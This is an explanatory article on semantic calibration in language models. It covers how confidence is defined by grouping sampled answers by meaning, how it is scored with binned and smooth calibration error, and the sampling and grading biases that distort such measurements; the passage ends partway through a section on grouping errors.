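# Semantic calibration in language models trained only on next-token prediction: whether it emerges and how to measure it

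## Confidence in the next word and confidence in the answer

A language model asked the same question many times will give answers that vary in wording and sometimes in substance. The model is semantically calibrated if the share of answers that agree in meaning matches how often such answers are right. Across questions where about 70% of its answers agree, for instance, the agreed answer should be correct about 70% of the time. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) reported that many models have this property despite being trained only to predict text, and offered a theory of why. If they are right, someone who cannot check a model's answer could still estimate how likely it is to be correct by asking the question repeatedly and counting how many answers agree.

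### Tokens, training and calibration

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which reaches the model as D, EEP, SEE and K. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before each draw. Temperature 1 leaves them unchanged, lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens even more, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more even.

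A base model has only been through pretraining, in which developers adjust it to lower its cross-entropy loss on an enormous collection of text. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. An instruct model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions. This further training, called post-training, can use imitation of example answers, people's preferences or reinforcement learning, which shifts a model toward outputs that earn a reward.

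Probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies. Kalai and colleagues, following Dawid (1982), explain this with a weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain every morning. At a minimum, her average forecast should equal the share of days with rain. Dawid's much stricter requirement is that, for every probability t, it should rain on a fraction t of the days for which she forecast t. If she forecast 70% on a hundred mornings, it should have rained on about seventy of those days.

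A forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. If it rains on three days in ten and she forecasts a 30% chance every morning, she is perfectly calibrated, but people can't use her forecasts to decide which days to carry an umbrella. She lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to wet days than to dry ones. Calibration also doesn't guarantee few mistakes. Kalai and colleagues argue that a calibrated base model is bound to make some. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, it should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

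Cross-entropy loss gives a reason to expect calibration in whatever a model predicts directly. Suppose a weather forecaster's loss each day is −log p (using natural logarithms), where p is the probability she gave to what then happened. On days when the true chance of rain is 70%, her average loss is 0.76 if she forecasts 90% and 0.61 if she forecasts 70%, which is the lowest possible. Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument about base models. If rescaling all of a model's probabilities above some threshold would lower its loss, training has missed an easy improvement, so a well-trained base model should have little miscalibration of that sort. They concede that a check at a single threshold is weaker than the usual measures of calibration. There is also a larger gap between the text a model assigns a probability to and the answer a person wants to rely on.

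### One answer, many strings

A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". These strings all give the same answer, but the model divides its probability among them.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) compares two cases. In the first, a model gives probability 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". No string has a probability above 0.5, which makes the model look very unsure, but the meaning Paris has probability 0.9. In the second case, "Rome" replaces "It's Paris" and keeps its 0.4, so the model really is unsure of the answer. The three string probabilities are the same in both cases, so nothing computed from them alone can distinguish the two. Entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, is 0.94 in both cases when computed over strings. Computed over meanings, it falls to 0.33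 in the first case and stays at 0.94 in the second.

The probability of a single token is also a poor measure of a model's confidence in its answer. If an answer opens with "The", the probability of that token mostly reflects a choice of phrasing. The probability of "Paris" a few tokens later applies only to an answer that has already begun "The capital of France is". Length also affects the probability of a whole string. That probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long strings tend to get low probabilities whether or not their content is in doubt.

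The splitting can even give a wrong answer the highest probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens when GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, has to name the most populous nation in North America. It gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but if the first option is written as "U.S. of A.", "Canada" gets the higher probability because hardly anyone writes "U.S. of A.". Conversely, strings that look almost identical can differ in meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) mentions a model that sometimes correctly gave the target of the cancer drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly gave it as KRAS G12D.

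A 2021 study by Jiang and others, cited by Kuhn and colleagues, found only a weak correlation between the log-probability of a generated answer and its correctness, which is unsurprising given these obstacles. Splitting probability among different wordings of the same answer would weaken that correlation even in a model whose probabilities for meanings were excellent.

### When one token is the whole answer

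Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem. If each option has a letter and the model only has to give the letter, the whole answer is one token, and researchers can compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D with the answer key. The clearest results on calibration up to 2023 came from such tests.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four Anthropic base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each prompt gave a question, listed the lettered options and ended with "Answer:". The questions came from BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks; MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects; and several smaller sets, including the somewhat adversarial TruthfulQA. To draw a calibration chart, they pooled the probabilities of all the options,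 right and wrong, sorted them into ten equal-sized groups, and plotted the share of correct options in each group against the group's average probability. To get a single number, they averaged the gap between those two values across ten such groups, this time counting only the model's top choice on each question.

The largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA. In almost all cases, calibration improved with model size, and it improved further when the prompt included a few solved examples. Across the BIG Bench tasks, Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable correlation between a model's accuracy on a task and its calibration on that task.

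These results depended a good deal on the question format. The model had to see the options before choosing. Without them, Kadavath and colleagues would not have expected calibration, because the model would split its probability between wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Calibration was also worse in BIG Bench's default format, where the model must write out the chosen option in full. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration dropped. Even the 52-billion-parameter model picked that option too rarely, and twenty solved examples in the prompt did not fix this.

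That failure makes it harder to generalize from the multiple-choice results. A model can compare listed options correctly and still be poor at judging whether any of them is true. However, Kadavath and colleagues also showed their models one proposed answer at a time, with "True" and "False" as the options, and the largest model was well calibrated except near the extremes, where it was overconfident.

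OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a much-cited comparison of the same model before and after post-training. OpenAI took a subset of MMLU and plotted accuracy against the probability that GPT-4 gave to each lettered option. The two generally matched for the base model but not for the post-trained model, and OpenAI wrote in the caption that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". On the multiple-choice parts of a separate set of exams, however, the base and post-trained models did equally well on average. Post-training seems to have changed how much probability GPT-4 gave to its answers without much changing how often they were right.

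Kadavath and colleagues had already seen similar damage in a quick experiment on models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, and a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired it on three evaluations. At that temperature, a 90–10 split between two options becomes roughly 71–29. A single temperature can work for all three evaluations only if the training had exaggerated the model's preferences fairly uniformly, which is a milder fault than scrambling them. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature could fix.

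*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found further support for an effect of scale, using practice questions for the US medical licensing examination. On questions where GPT-4 gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. Its predecessor GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. The researchers suggested that calibration may improve with scale, but this comparison is weak evidence because the two commercial models differ in much besides size. The researchers could test calibration only on multiple-choice questions and called the calibration of long-form answers an open area of research.

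Few developers have followed OpenAI in publishing calibration plots. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They offer this as an illustration, not a full survey, but it means that anyone interested in the calibration of current commercial models has to rely on outside measurements.

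### Where a confidence number can come from

When the answer is free text, a researcher has to decide what counts as the model's confidence. One candidate is the probability of the tokens or of the whole string. Every language model assigns these probabilities by construction, but they have all the problems of the Paris example.

Another method is to ask the model to state its confidence, for example "I am 80% sure". This works for almost any task, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that for instruct models, stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than the raw probabilities. But the stated figure is generated text, and it changes with the phrasing of the prompt. In a hybrid method, Kadavath and colleagues had a model propose an answer, asked it whether that answer was true, and measured the probability it assigned to the token for "True". These probabilities were reasonably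 well calibrated when the prompt included solved examples, but without them they were typically close to 50% and poorly calibrated.

The remaining candidate is agreement among sampled answers. A researcher asks the model the same question many times, groups the answers by meaning and counts each group. If 35 of 50 answers mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. This method doesn't require the model's probabilities, so it works even when a company exposes only the model's text.

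Farquhar and colleagues showed that such agreement helps predict whether an answer is correct. They sampled ten answers per question from several instruct models, grouped them by meaning and computed the entropy over the groups. They scored this measure by AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, entropy over meanings scored 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy over strings. However, AUROC measures discrimination, not calibration. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a method could halve every confidence it reports, keep the same AUROC and be badly calibrated.

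Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that signals of confidence are not interchangeable, and that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is badly calibrated, or the reverse. Semantic calibration concerns agreement among sampled answers, so evidence about token probabilities or stated confidence bears on it only indirectly.

### Why emergence would be surprising

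The cross-entropy loss does not account for meaning. Suppose the next word in a training text is "mother". The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to "mother", so putting probability on "mom" instead raises the loss as much as putting it on "Tuesday". *Beyond Tokens* (2026) uses "mom", "mommy" and "mother" as its example of one concept in several forms, and treats this mismatch between loss and meaning as a reason to train models on concepts directly.

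Good calibration on tokens does not automatically carry over to answers, because small errors on each token can compound. If a model gives each token in a ten-token answer a probability of 0.99 when 0.97 would be correct, it gives the whole string a probability of about 0.90 when the correct figure is about 0.74. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of many such strings, and their errors may cancel or add up.

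A perfect model of text would not have this problem, because if every string had the right probability, every group of strings would too. But real models are imperfect, and even a perfect one would match what people write, which is not always true. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore saw no reason in advance to expect semantic calibration from ordinary pretraining.

Nakkiran and colleagues call semantic calibration "emergent" because it is a regularity that arises from the training process although nobody built it in as a goal. Many machine learning researchers use the word differently, for abilities that appear only when models become large. In Nakkiran and colleagues' sense, semantic calibration would be emergent even if the smallest base model had it, so the improvement with size that Kadavath and colleagues measured on lettered options is a separate matter.

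## How semantic calibration is defined and computed

Testing whether pretraining produces semantic calibration first requires deciding which strings count as the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues include the rule for grouping answers in their definition, so any claim of calibration is relative to a particular rule.

### From strings to a confidence

The definition starts with a collapsing function, B, which takes a question and an answer string and returns a class. For the question about the capital of France, a sensible B puts "Paris" and "It's Paris" in one class and "Rome" in another. B takes the question as input because the same answer, such as "the second one", can mean different things after different questions. There can be any finite number of classes.

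Given a question x, a model assigns a probability p(z | x) to every possible answer string z. Adding up these probabilities within a class k gives the probability that the model's answer will fall in that class:

π(k) = Σ p(z | x), over all strings z that B puts in class k

These sums make up the answer distribution, π. In the earlier example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", π is 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London. The semantic confidence, c, is the probability of the most likely class. B also assigns a class to the dataset's reference answer. The semantic accuracy, a, is 1 if the reference answer falls in the most likely class and 0 if it doesn't.

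On a single question, a is either 0 or 1, so it can't match a confidence of 0.7. Calibration is a property of averages over many questions. A model is B-confidence-calibrated on a collection of questions if

E[a − c | c] = 0

where E stands for an average. In words, for every value of c that occurs, the questions with confidence c have an average accuracy of c. When B groups strings by meaning, this is semantic calibration.

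The outcome can depend on B as much as on the model. If B gives every string its own class, c is the probability of the most likely string, and an answer is correct only if it matches the reference word for word. If B puts all strings in one class, confidence and accuracy are both 1 on every question, so every model passes and the test is uninformative. Multiple-choice tests are a special case in which B maps each answer to its letter. The theory allows any B, even one that sorts answers by their first letter, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect a model to be calibrated for some choices of B and not for others.

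Semantic calibration also depends on the set of questions. If the answers a model gives with 70% confidence are right 90% of the time in geography and 50% of the time in history, the model is perfectly calibrated at 70% on an equal mixture of the two subjects but badly calibrated on either one alone. A claim that a model is semantically calibrated is therefore incomplete without the name of the dataset.

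### Why only the top answer counts

B-confidence-calibration concerns only the most likely class, whereas full calibration, or canonical calibration, concerns the whole answer distribution. For example, across all questions where a model gives three particular classes the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, full calibration requires those classes to be correct 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. For confidence calibration, it is enough that the top class is correct on 60% of these questions, even if the class with probability 0.1 is correct on all of the other 40%. Confidence calibration also pools these questions with all others that have a top probability of 0.6, however the remaining 0.4 is divided.

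*On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, 2024) illustrates the limits of such weaker definitions with an image classifier. Even if the classifier's probabilities for "cat" and for "dog" are each calibrated, their sum can be a badly calibrated estimate of the chance that a picture shows either animal. Confidence calibration has the same limitation. Semantic calibration therefore doesn't guarantee that adding a language model's probabilities for Rome and Milan gives a calibrated estimate of the chance that the answer is an Italian city.

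Full calibration would give that guarantee, but nobody could check it when there are many classes. Gopalan and colleagues prove that telling a perfectly calibrated predictor from one that is far from calibrated takes a number of labelled examples exponential in the number of classes. Their argument uses a predictor that makes an enormous number of clearly different predictions, all equally often. If the correct class is drawn afresh from the predicted probabilities each time a prediction comes up, the predictor is perfectly calibrated. If the correct class is instead drawn once for each prediction and then kept, the predictor is far from calibrated, because a prediction of 60%, 30% and 10% for three classes always goes with the same class. A tester can't tell these two cases apart until some prediction comes up twice. By the birthday paradox, the number of examples this takes is roughly the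 square root of the number of distinct predictions. With 2^100 distinct predictions, the tester would need on the order of 2^50 examples, about a quadrillion.

Open-ended questions make this worse, since a model will almost never give the same probabilities to the same answers on two different questions. Gopalan and colleagues propose a compromise, projected smooth calibration, which covers sums of class probabilities, such as the probability of "cat or dog". The number of examples it needs grows as k^O(1/α), where k is the number of classes and α is the tolerated error. This is polynomial in k for a fixed α, but it is little help when there are thousands of possible answers and α is small.

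Confidence calibration avoids the problem because it reduces each question to one number between 0 and 1 and one yes-or-no outcome, however many classes there are. Nakkiran and colleagues claim only this kind of calibration for language models and consider full calibration too strong to hold in general.

### Sampling and grouping the answers

Nakkiran and colleagues estimate the answer distribution by sampling from the model, because nobody can list every string that means "Paris" and add up the probabilities. They used four datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), SimpleQA (harder factual questions), GSM8K (grade-school math word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level math). They took 10,000 random questions from each dataset, or the whole dataset if it was smaller.

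Every prompt contains five solved examples from the dataset, followed by the new question. The examples show the model what an answer looks like, and the researchers wrote them in three styles. In the "concise" style, the answer is a single word, phrase or number, and in the "sentence" style, it is a complete sentence. In the chain-of-thought style, used only for mathematics, the model writes out its reasoning before the final answer. For the sentence style, the researchers varied the construction of the example sentences so that models would vary theirs. The same answer then appears in many wordings, which tests whether the method groups these wordings together.

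The model answers each question 50 times at temperature 1, or 500,000 answers for 10,000 questions. The temperature matters because semantic calibration is defined using the model's own probabilities. At a lower temperature, a model choosing between one-token answers would give its top answer more often without that answer being any more accurate.

The researchers then reduce each answer to a short standard form. They use simple string processing for the concise and chain-of-thought styles. For full sentences, they use a second language model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, which sees the question and the response and returns only the core answer. They instruct this model to expand abbreviations, write numbers as digits, put dates in a standard format and keep only the most precise part of a location, so that "Seattle, Washington" becomes "Seattle". It must not correct a wrong answer or fill in missing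 information. Some models reasoned at length even when prompted for only an answer, so the researchers dropped overlong responses from the concise mathematics runs.

In mathematics, the standard forms are numbers or expressions, which a program can compare directly. For the other questions, the same answer can still appear in different forms after extraction, such as "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle". The researchers therefore give the same Qwen model the question and two responses, and ask it to reply yes or no to whether the responses agree on the answer. They use these replies to sort the responses into classes.

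This is a variation on the method of Kuhn and colleagues, who used a much smaller classifier trained to recognise entailment (whether one text implies another). They put two answers in the same class if each, read together with the question, implied the other. Under that rule, "Paris" and "Paris, on the Seine" might fall into different classes, because the first doesn't mention the river. A judge that only checks whether two responses agree on the answer is probably more lenient. To reduce computation, Kuhn and colleagues compared each new answer with one member of every existing class instead of with all earlier answers, which would take 1,225 comparisons for 50 answers.

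Both approaches are accurate but imperfect. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that their classifier was right on 92.7% for TriviaQA and 95.5% for CoQA, a dataset of questions about a given passage. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that groupings by a language model and by an entailment classifier agreed with a human rater's on roughly 80 to 90% of pairs.

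### One question, worked through

Suppose a model answers the question about France ten times, and seven answers mean Paris, two mean Rome and one means Berlin. The estimated answer distribution is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the semantic confidence is 0.7. Since the reference answer is Paris, the question contributes the pair (0.7, 1) to the evaluation. If the reference answer were Rome, the pair would be (0.7, 0), even though two of the ten answers would be right.

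The top answer needs only a plurality. If three answers meant Paris and the other seven each meant something different, Paris would still be the top answer, with a confidence of 0.3. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* that the top answer's share of a small sample tends to overstate its true probability.

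The 0.7 applies to the answer that wins the vote, which may differ from the first answer the model writes. Suppose that many questions each have the distribution 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and that the three classes are correct in those proportions. The plurality answer is then right 70% of the time, but a single answer drawn at random is right only 54% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1). Someone who asks once and applies the model's typical confidence to the reply will trust that reply too much.

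Agreement also doesn't guarantee correctness. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can have a confidence of 1 and still be wrong in every sample. A calibration test measures whether high agreement goes with high accuracy.

### Semantic entropy and other earlier measures

Researchers were counting agreement among samples before anyone claimed that the counts were calibrated. In 2023, Xuezhi Wang and others introduced self-consistency, which aims to improve chain-of-thought reasoning by sampling several chains and keeping the most common final answer. The share of chains that reach this answer can also serve as a confidence. Jason Wei and others used the same kind of share in 2024, when they introduced SimpleQA, and grouped answers by matching strings. String matching can group answers that differ in some trivial ways, but it misses most rewordings. Nakkiran and colleagues say their measure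 is essentially the "empirical semantic confidence" that Lamb and others defined in 2025. Nakkiran and colleagues added the freedom to choose B, which lets them prove results that don't depend on one notion of meaning.

Semantic entropy belongs to the same family. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and the 2024 *Nature* paper by Farquhar and others is, as *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) notes, the journal version of that work. The formula uses the whole answer distribution:

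SE = −Σ π(k) log π(k), over all classes k

The entropy of the ten answers about France is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23, or about 0.80 nats (the unit for entropy computed with natural logarithms). If all ten answers had meant Paris, the entropy would have been 0.

Kuhn and colleagues added up the probabilities that the model gave to the sampled strings in each class, rather than counting the samples. In some experiments they also adjusted these probabilities for length, since long strings otherwise contribute more to the entropy. The adjustment may help to separate right answers from wrong ones, but the result is no longer the probability that the model will give a particular answer, so a calibration test should use the share of samples in each class.

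Entropy and confidence can rank questions differently. If seven of ten answers to a question agree and the other three all differ from one another, the confidence is 0.7 and the entropy is 0.94. If the answers to another question split six to four, the confidence is 0.6 and the entropy is 0.67. The first question has the higher confidence, but it also has the higher entropy, which indicates greater uncertainty.

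More basically, a result about semantic entropy isn't a result about calibration because calibration compares a stated probability with a frequency, and an entropy of 0.80 nats isn't a probability. Entropy can even exceed 1, since fifty answers with fifty different meanings have an entropy of 3.9 nats. A person can still use entropy to rank questions and decide which answers to check first.

AUROC measures only ranking, so it can stay almost the same when calibration gets much worse. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of easy questions, with confidence 0.9, and hard ones, with confidence 0.6, and always splits its answers between two classes. A calibrated model would be right on 90% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones. An overconfident model with identical answer distributions might be right on only 60% and 30%. Both models have higher entropy on the hard questions, and the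 AUROC is 0.70 for the calibrated model and 0.65 for the overconfident one, if ties count half. That small difference doesn't show that the overconfident model overstates its accuracy by 30 percentage points on both kinds of question. One could use questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts entropy into a probability of being right, but the calibration would then come from the curve rather than from pretraining.

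### From pairs to a calibration error

After sampling and grouping, each question has become a pair of confidence and accuracy. Take a set of 300 questions:

| Confidence | Questions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 85 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 62 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The binned calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of questions in each group. In this example it is (0.05 + 0.02 + 0.00) / 3, or about 0.023. The model is overconfident at 0.9 and slightly underconfident at 0.6. The formula uses absolute values, so these errors don't cancel. If they did, the result would be 0.01. On a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence, the point for 0.9 would lie a little below the diagonal and the point for 0.6 a little above it.

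With 50 samples, confidence can be any multiple of 0.02, and some values may occur on only a few questions. Researchers therefore usually sort the questions into bins by confidence and compare average confidence with average accuracy in each bin. Wang and colleagues, for example, use ten bins of equal width.

But the result can depend heavily on the choice of bins. Here is a numerical version of an example from *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022). Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.49 on half the questions and gets them all wrong, and a confidence of 0.51 on the other half and gets them all right. With ten equal bins, the boundary at 0.5 separates the two halves. Each half has a gap of 0.49 between confidence and accuracy, so the calibration error is 0.49, which is very high. With eleven equal bins, all the answers fall in the middle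 bin, where average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.5, so the error is 0. The example is artificial, but the paper cites two studies of real models in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models looked better calibrated.

### SmoothECE

Nakkiran and colleagues therefore use a measure without bins, SmoothECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, had developed (ECE stands for expected calibration error). It starts from the difference a − c for each question and spreads that difference over nearby confidence values with a bell curve of width σ, the bandwidth. At every point on the confidence axis, the spread-out differences add up, so errors in opposite directions cancel if they occur at similar confidences. SmoothECE is the total absolute size of what remains:

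smECE = ∫ | (1/n) Σ K(t, cᵢ) (aᵢ − cᵢ) | dt

Here n is the number of questions, K is the bell curve, t runs from 0 to 1, and the sum is over all questions. Near 0 and 1, any part of a bell curve that would fall outside the range is reflected back inside.

For the set of 300 questions and a bandwidth of 0.05, SmoothECE is 0.023, the same as the binned error, because the three confidence levels are too far apart for their curves to overlap much. In the example with confidences of 0.49 and 0.51, most of the error cancels and SmoothECE is about 0.08. The binned error for that example could be 0.49 or 0 depending on where the bin boundaries fall, but SmoothECE doesn't use bins.

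Increasing the bandwidth σ widens the curve, which never raises the score and usually lowers it. Błasiok and Nakkiran use this to choose the bandwidth automatically, by finding the one value of σ at which the score equals σ, and they report that value. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) highlights this feature because it leaves users with nothing to tune. The review also warns of a different metric with the same name, which smooths the outcomes instead of the differences and has a fixed bandwidth of 0.01.

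Nakkiran and colleagues fixed the bandwidth at 0.05 instead of choosing it automatically. Their scores are therefore much like a binned error with bins 0.05 wide, which makes them easier to interpret and compare with earlier work. They acknowledge that a fixed bandwidth gives a somewhat weaker mathematical guarantee.

### What a low score guarantees

That guarantee concerns the distance from calibration, which Błasiok and colleagues define as the smallest average change to a model's confidences that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the example with 0.49 and 0.51, changing every confidence to 0.50 would be enough, so the distance is at most 0.01. This fits the intuition that such a model is almost calibrated, even though its unbinned calibration error is 0.49.

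The exact distance depends on which question received which confidence, and a list of confidence–accuracy pairs doesn't contain that information. What the pairs do determine is a "lower distance", d, which is never larger than the true one. With a bandwidth of σ, it satisfies

d − σ ≤ smECE ≤ (1 + 1/σ) d

At σ = 0.05, the lower distance is therefore at least the score divided by 21 and at most the score plus 0.05. With a score of 0.02, the lower distance could be anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.07. Even a perfect score of 0 only ensures that the lower distance is at most 0.05.

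Błasiok and Nakkiran interpret a score of 0.02 to mean that changing the confidences, partly at random, by no more than 0.07 on average could make them perfectly calibrated. If each question must receive one fixed confidence, the necessary change can be larger, up to the order of the square root of the lower distance. Błasiok and colleagues prove that no measure based on the pairs alone can avoid a gap of this kind.

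So a near-zero score at this bandwidth rules out large, systematic overconfidence or underconfidence across a broad range of confidences. If a model's accuracy were ten percentage points below its confidence everywhere, the score would be about 0.10. But errors can largely cancel out in the score if they alternate in direction within a few hundredths of confidence, or if they go in opposite directions for different kinds of questions with the same confidence, such as geography and history.

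A low score also doesn't mean that the confidences are useful. The forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning would get a perfect score. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) criticises the standard SmoothECE diagrams for leaving out sharpness, roughly how much the confidences vary informatively between questions. It argues that without sharpness, two well-calibrated methods are hard to compare. Nakkiran and colleagues' diagrams partly address this by showing two histograms of confidence beneath each calibration curve, one for the questions the model got right and one for those it got wrong. If the histograms have the same shape, confidence doesn't help to tell right answers from wrong ones, however closely the curve follows the diagonal.

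## Errors that the measurement itself introduces

A calibration score depends on both the model and how researchers sample, group and grade its answers. Mistakes in these steps can make a calibrated model look overconfident or underconfident. They can also offset a model's real miscalibration and make its score look better than it should.

### Picking the winner and scoring it on the same samples

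Suppose a model gives each of two answers to a question with probability 0.5, so its semantic confidence is 0.5. Ten samples split five to five only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, one answer is ahead by chance, and the researcher records that answer's share, which is 0.6 or more, as the model's confidence. The recorded confidence averages about 0.62 with ten samples and about 0.56 with 50. For an even number of samples n, the average exceeds 0.5 by C(n, n/2) / 2^(n+1), which is roughly 0.4/√n. Here C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the samples.

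The top answer's share of the samples tends to overestimate its probability, because the same samples are used to pick the top answer and to measure its share. Wang and colleagues identify this as the winner's curse from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the prize. The error grows with the number of answers that have a realistic chance of coming first. If ten answers each have a probability of 0.1, the top answer's share of 50 samples averages about 0.17.

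Sem-ECE, the framework that Wang and colleagues proposed in May 2026, includes both this same-sample estimator and a held-out estimator. The held-out estimator takes the most common answer from one batch of samples and measures its share of a second batch. Because the second batch played no part in choosing the answer, this share equals the answer's true probability on average. In the example with two equally likely answers, the average share is 0.5 whichever answer is chosen, so the bias disappears.

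When the true probabilities differ, however, the held-out estimator underestimates confidence. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, the less likely answer will win in about 27% of first batches of ten samples (counting half of the ties), and its share of the second batch will then average 0.4. The held-out confidence therefore averages 0.547 instead of 0.6. The table gives the averages for a model with two possible answers and a winner picked from ten samples.

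| True probabilities | Same-sample confidence | Held-out confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.623 | 0.500 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.629 | 0.512 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.647 | 0.547 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.712 | 0.660 |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.801 | 0.788 |

How quickly both biases shrink with more samples depends on the margin, the difference in probability between the top two answers. Wang and colleagues prove that when the margin is wide, the biases shrink exponentially as the number of samples grows. When it is narrow, they shrink only with the square root of that number, so halving them takes four times as many samples.

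The held-out estimator has the smaller bias when the margin is below about 0.61 × √(p/n), where p is the combined probability of the top two answers and n is the number of samples used to pick the winner. If the model has only two answers, this threshold is 0.19 for 10 samples and 0.087 for 50, so the held-out estimator is closer to the truth in the second row of the table and very slightly farther from it in the third. Wang and colleagues extend the result from single questions to the calibration error of a whole dataset. If all the questions have margins this narrow and the model is overconfident on average, the held-out error is closer to the error that unlimited samples would give.

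The tests of the theory covered five commercial models and three question sets, which were SimpleQA, PopQA (questions about obscure people and things) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from many fields). Each model answered each question 50 times. The same-sample estimator used all 50 answers, while the held-out estimator used 25 to pick the most common answer and the other 25 to measure its share, averaged over ten random splits. As the number of samples rose from 10 to 50, the two estimators' calibration errors approached each other from opposite sides. On narrow-margin questions, the gap between them shrank slightly faster than the square-root rule predicts. Over whole question sets, the gap at 50 samples was small, between 0.006 and 0.020.

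The held-out error was the lower of the two for all 15 combinations of model and question set. This doesn't show that it is more accurate, because the models were overconfident, and any method that reports lower confidences will tend to give overconfident models lower errors. Wang and colleagues' own analysis includes a range of margins where the held-out estimator gives a calibration error that is lower but farther from the true value.

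### What the bias does to results for base models

Nakkiran and colleagues used the same-sample estimator with 50 samples. This can make a base model look overconfident even when each of its answers is correct as often as its probability implies. When two answers each have probability 0.5, the chosen one is right half the time, but its recorded confidence averages 0.56, so the model looks overconfident by about 0.06. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the apparent overconfidence is about 0.02, and with 0.8 and 0.2 it is negligible. If a fifth of the questions in a dataset were two-way ties, they would add about 0.01 to the calibration error.

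So this bias can't explain why base models look calibrated. It makes both calibrated and overconfident models look slightly worse calibrated than they are. It could make a model that is underconfident on close questions look better calibrated, because it raises the recorded confidence toward the accuracy, but with 50 samples it could hide only a few percentage points of underconfidence.

The held-out estimator has an advantage here that doesn't depend on overconfidence. If each answer is correct with the probability the model gives it, the average held-out confidence equals the average accuracy of the chosen answer. With ten samples and two answers whose probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, both averages are 54.7%. But this requires every answer's probability to be accurate, a stronger assumption than the confidence calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues claim.

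Holding out samples also makes the estimates noisier. Even without any bias, if an answer's true probability is 0.7, its share of 50 samples will typically be off by about 0.065, which is more than the 0.05 bandwidth that Nakkiran and colleagues use for SmoothECE. With a single held-out batch of 25, the typical error rises to about 0.09. This noise mixes questions with different true confidences at the same point on a reliability diagram, so fine detail in the curve means little.

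The number of samples also affects the measured calibration error, so a score from five samples is not directly comparable to one from 50. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, varied the number from 5 to 25 for a Llama model on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The error fell as the number rose, with most of the drop by about ten samples. The model was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the measurement.

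### When a judge splits one meaning or merges two

The judge that groups the answers can make two kinds of mistake. One is to split answers that mean the same thing into separate groups. In the earlier example, seven of ten answers mean Paris, two mean Rome and one means Berlin. If the judge splits the Paris answers into groups of four and three, the confidence falls from 0.7 to 0.4. The top answer is still correct, so the model looks less confident than it should. A split can also change the top answer. If five of the ten answers mean Paris and four mean Rome, splitting the Paris answers into groups of three and two puts Rome on top. A correct answer with confidence 0.5 is then replaced by an incorrect one with confidence 0.4.

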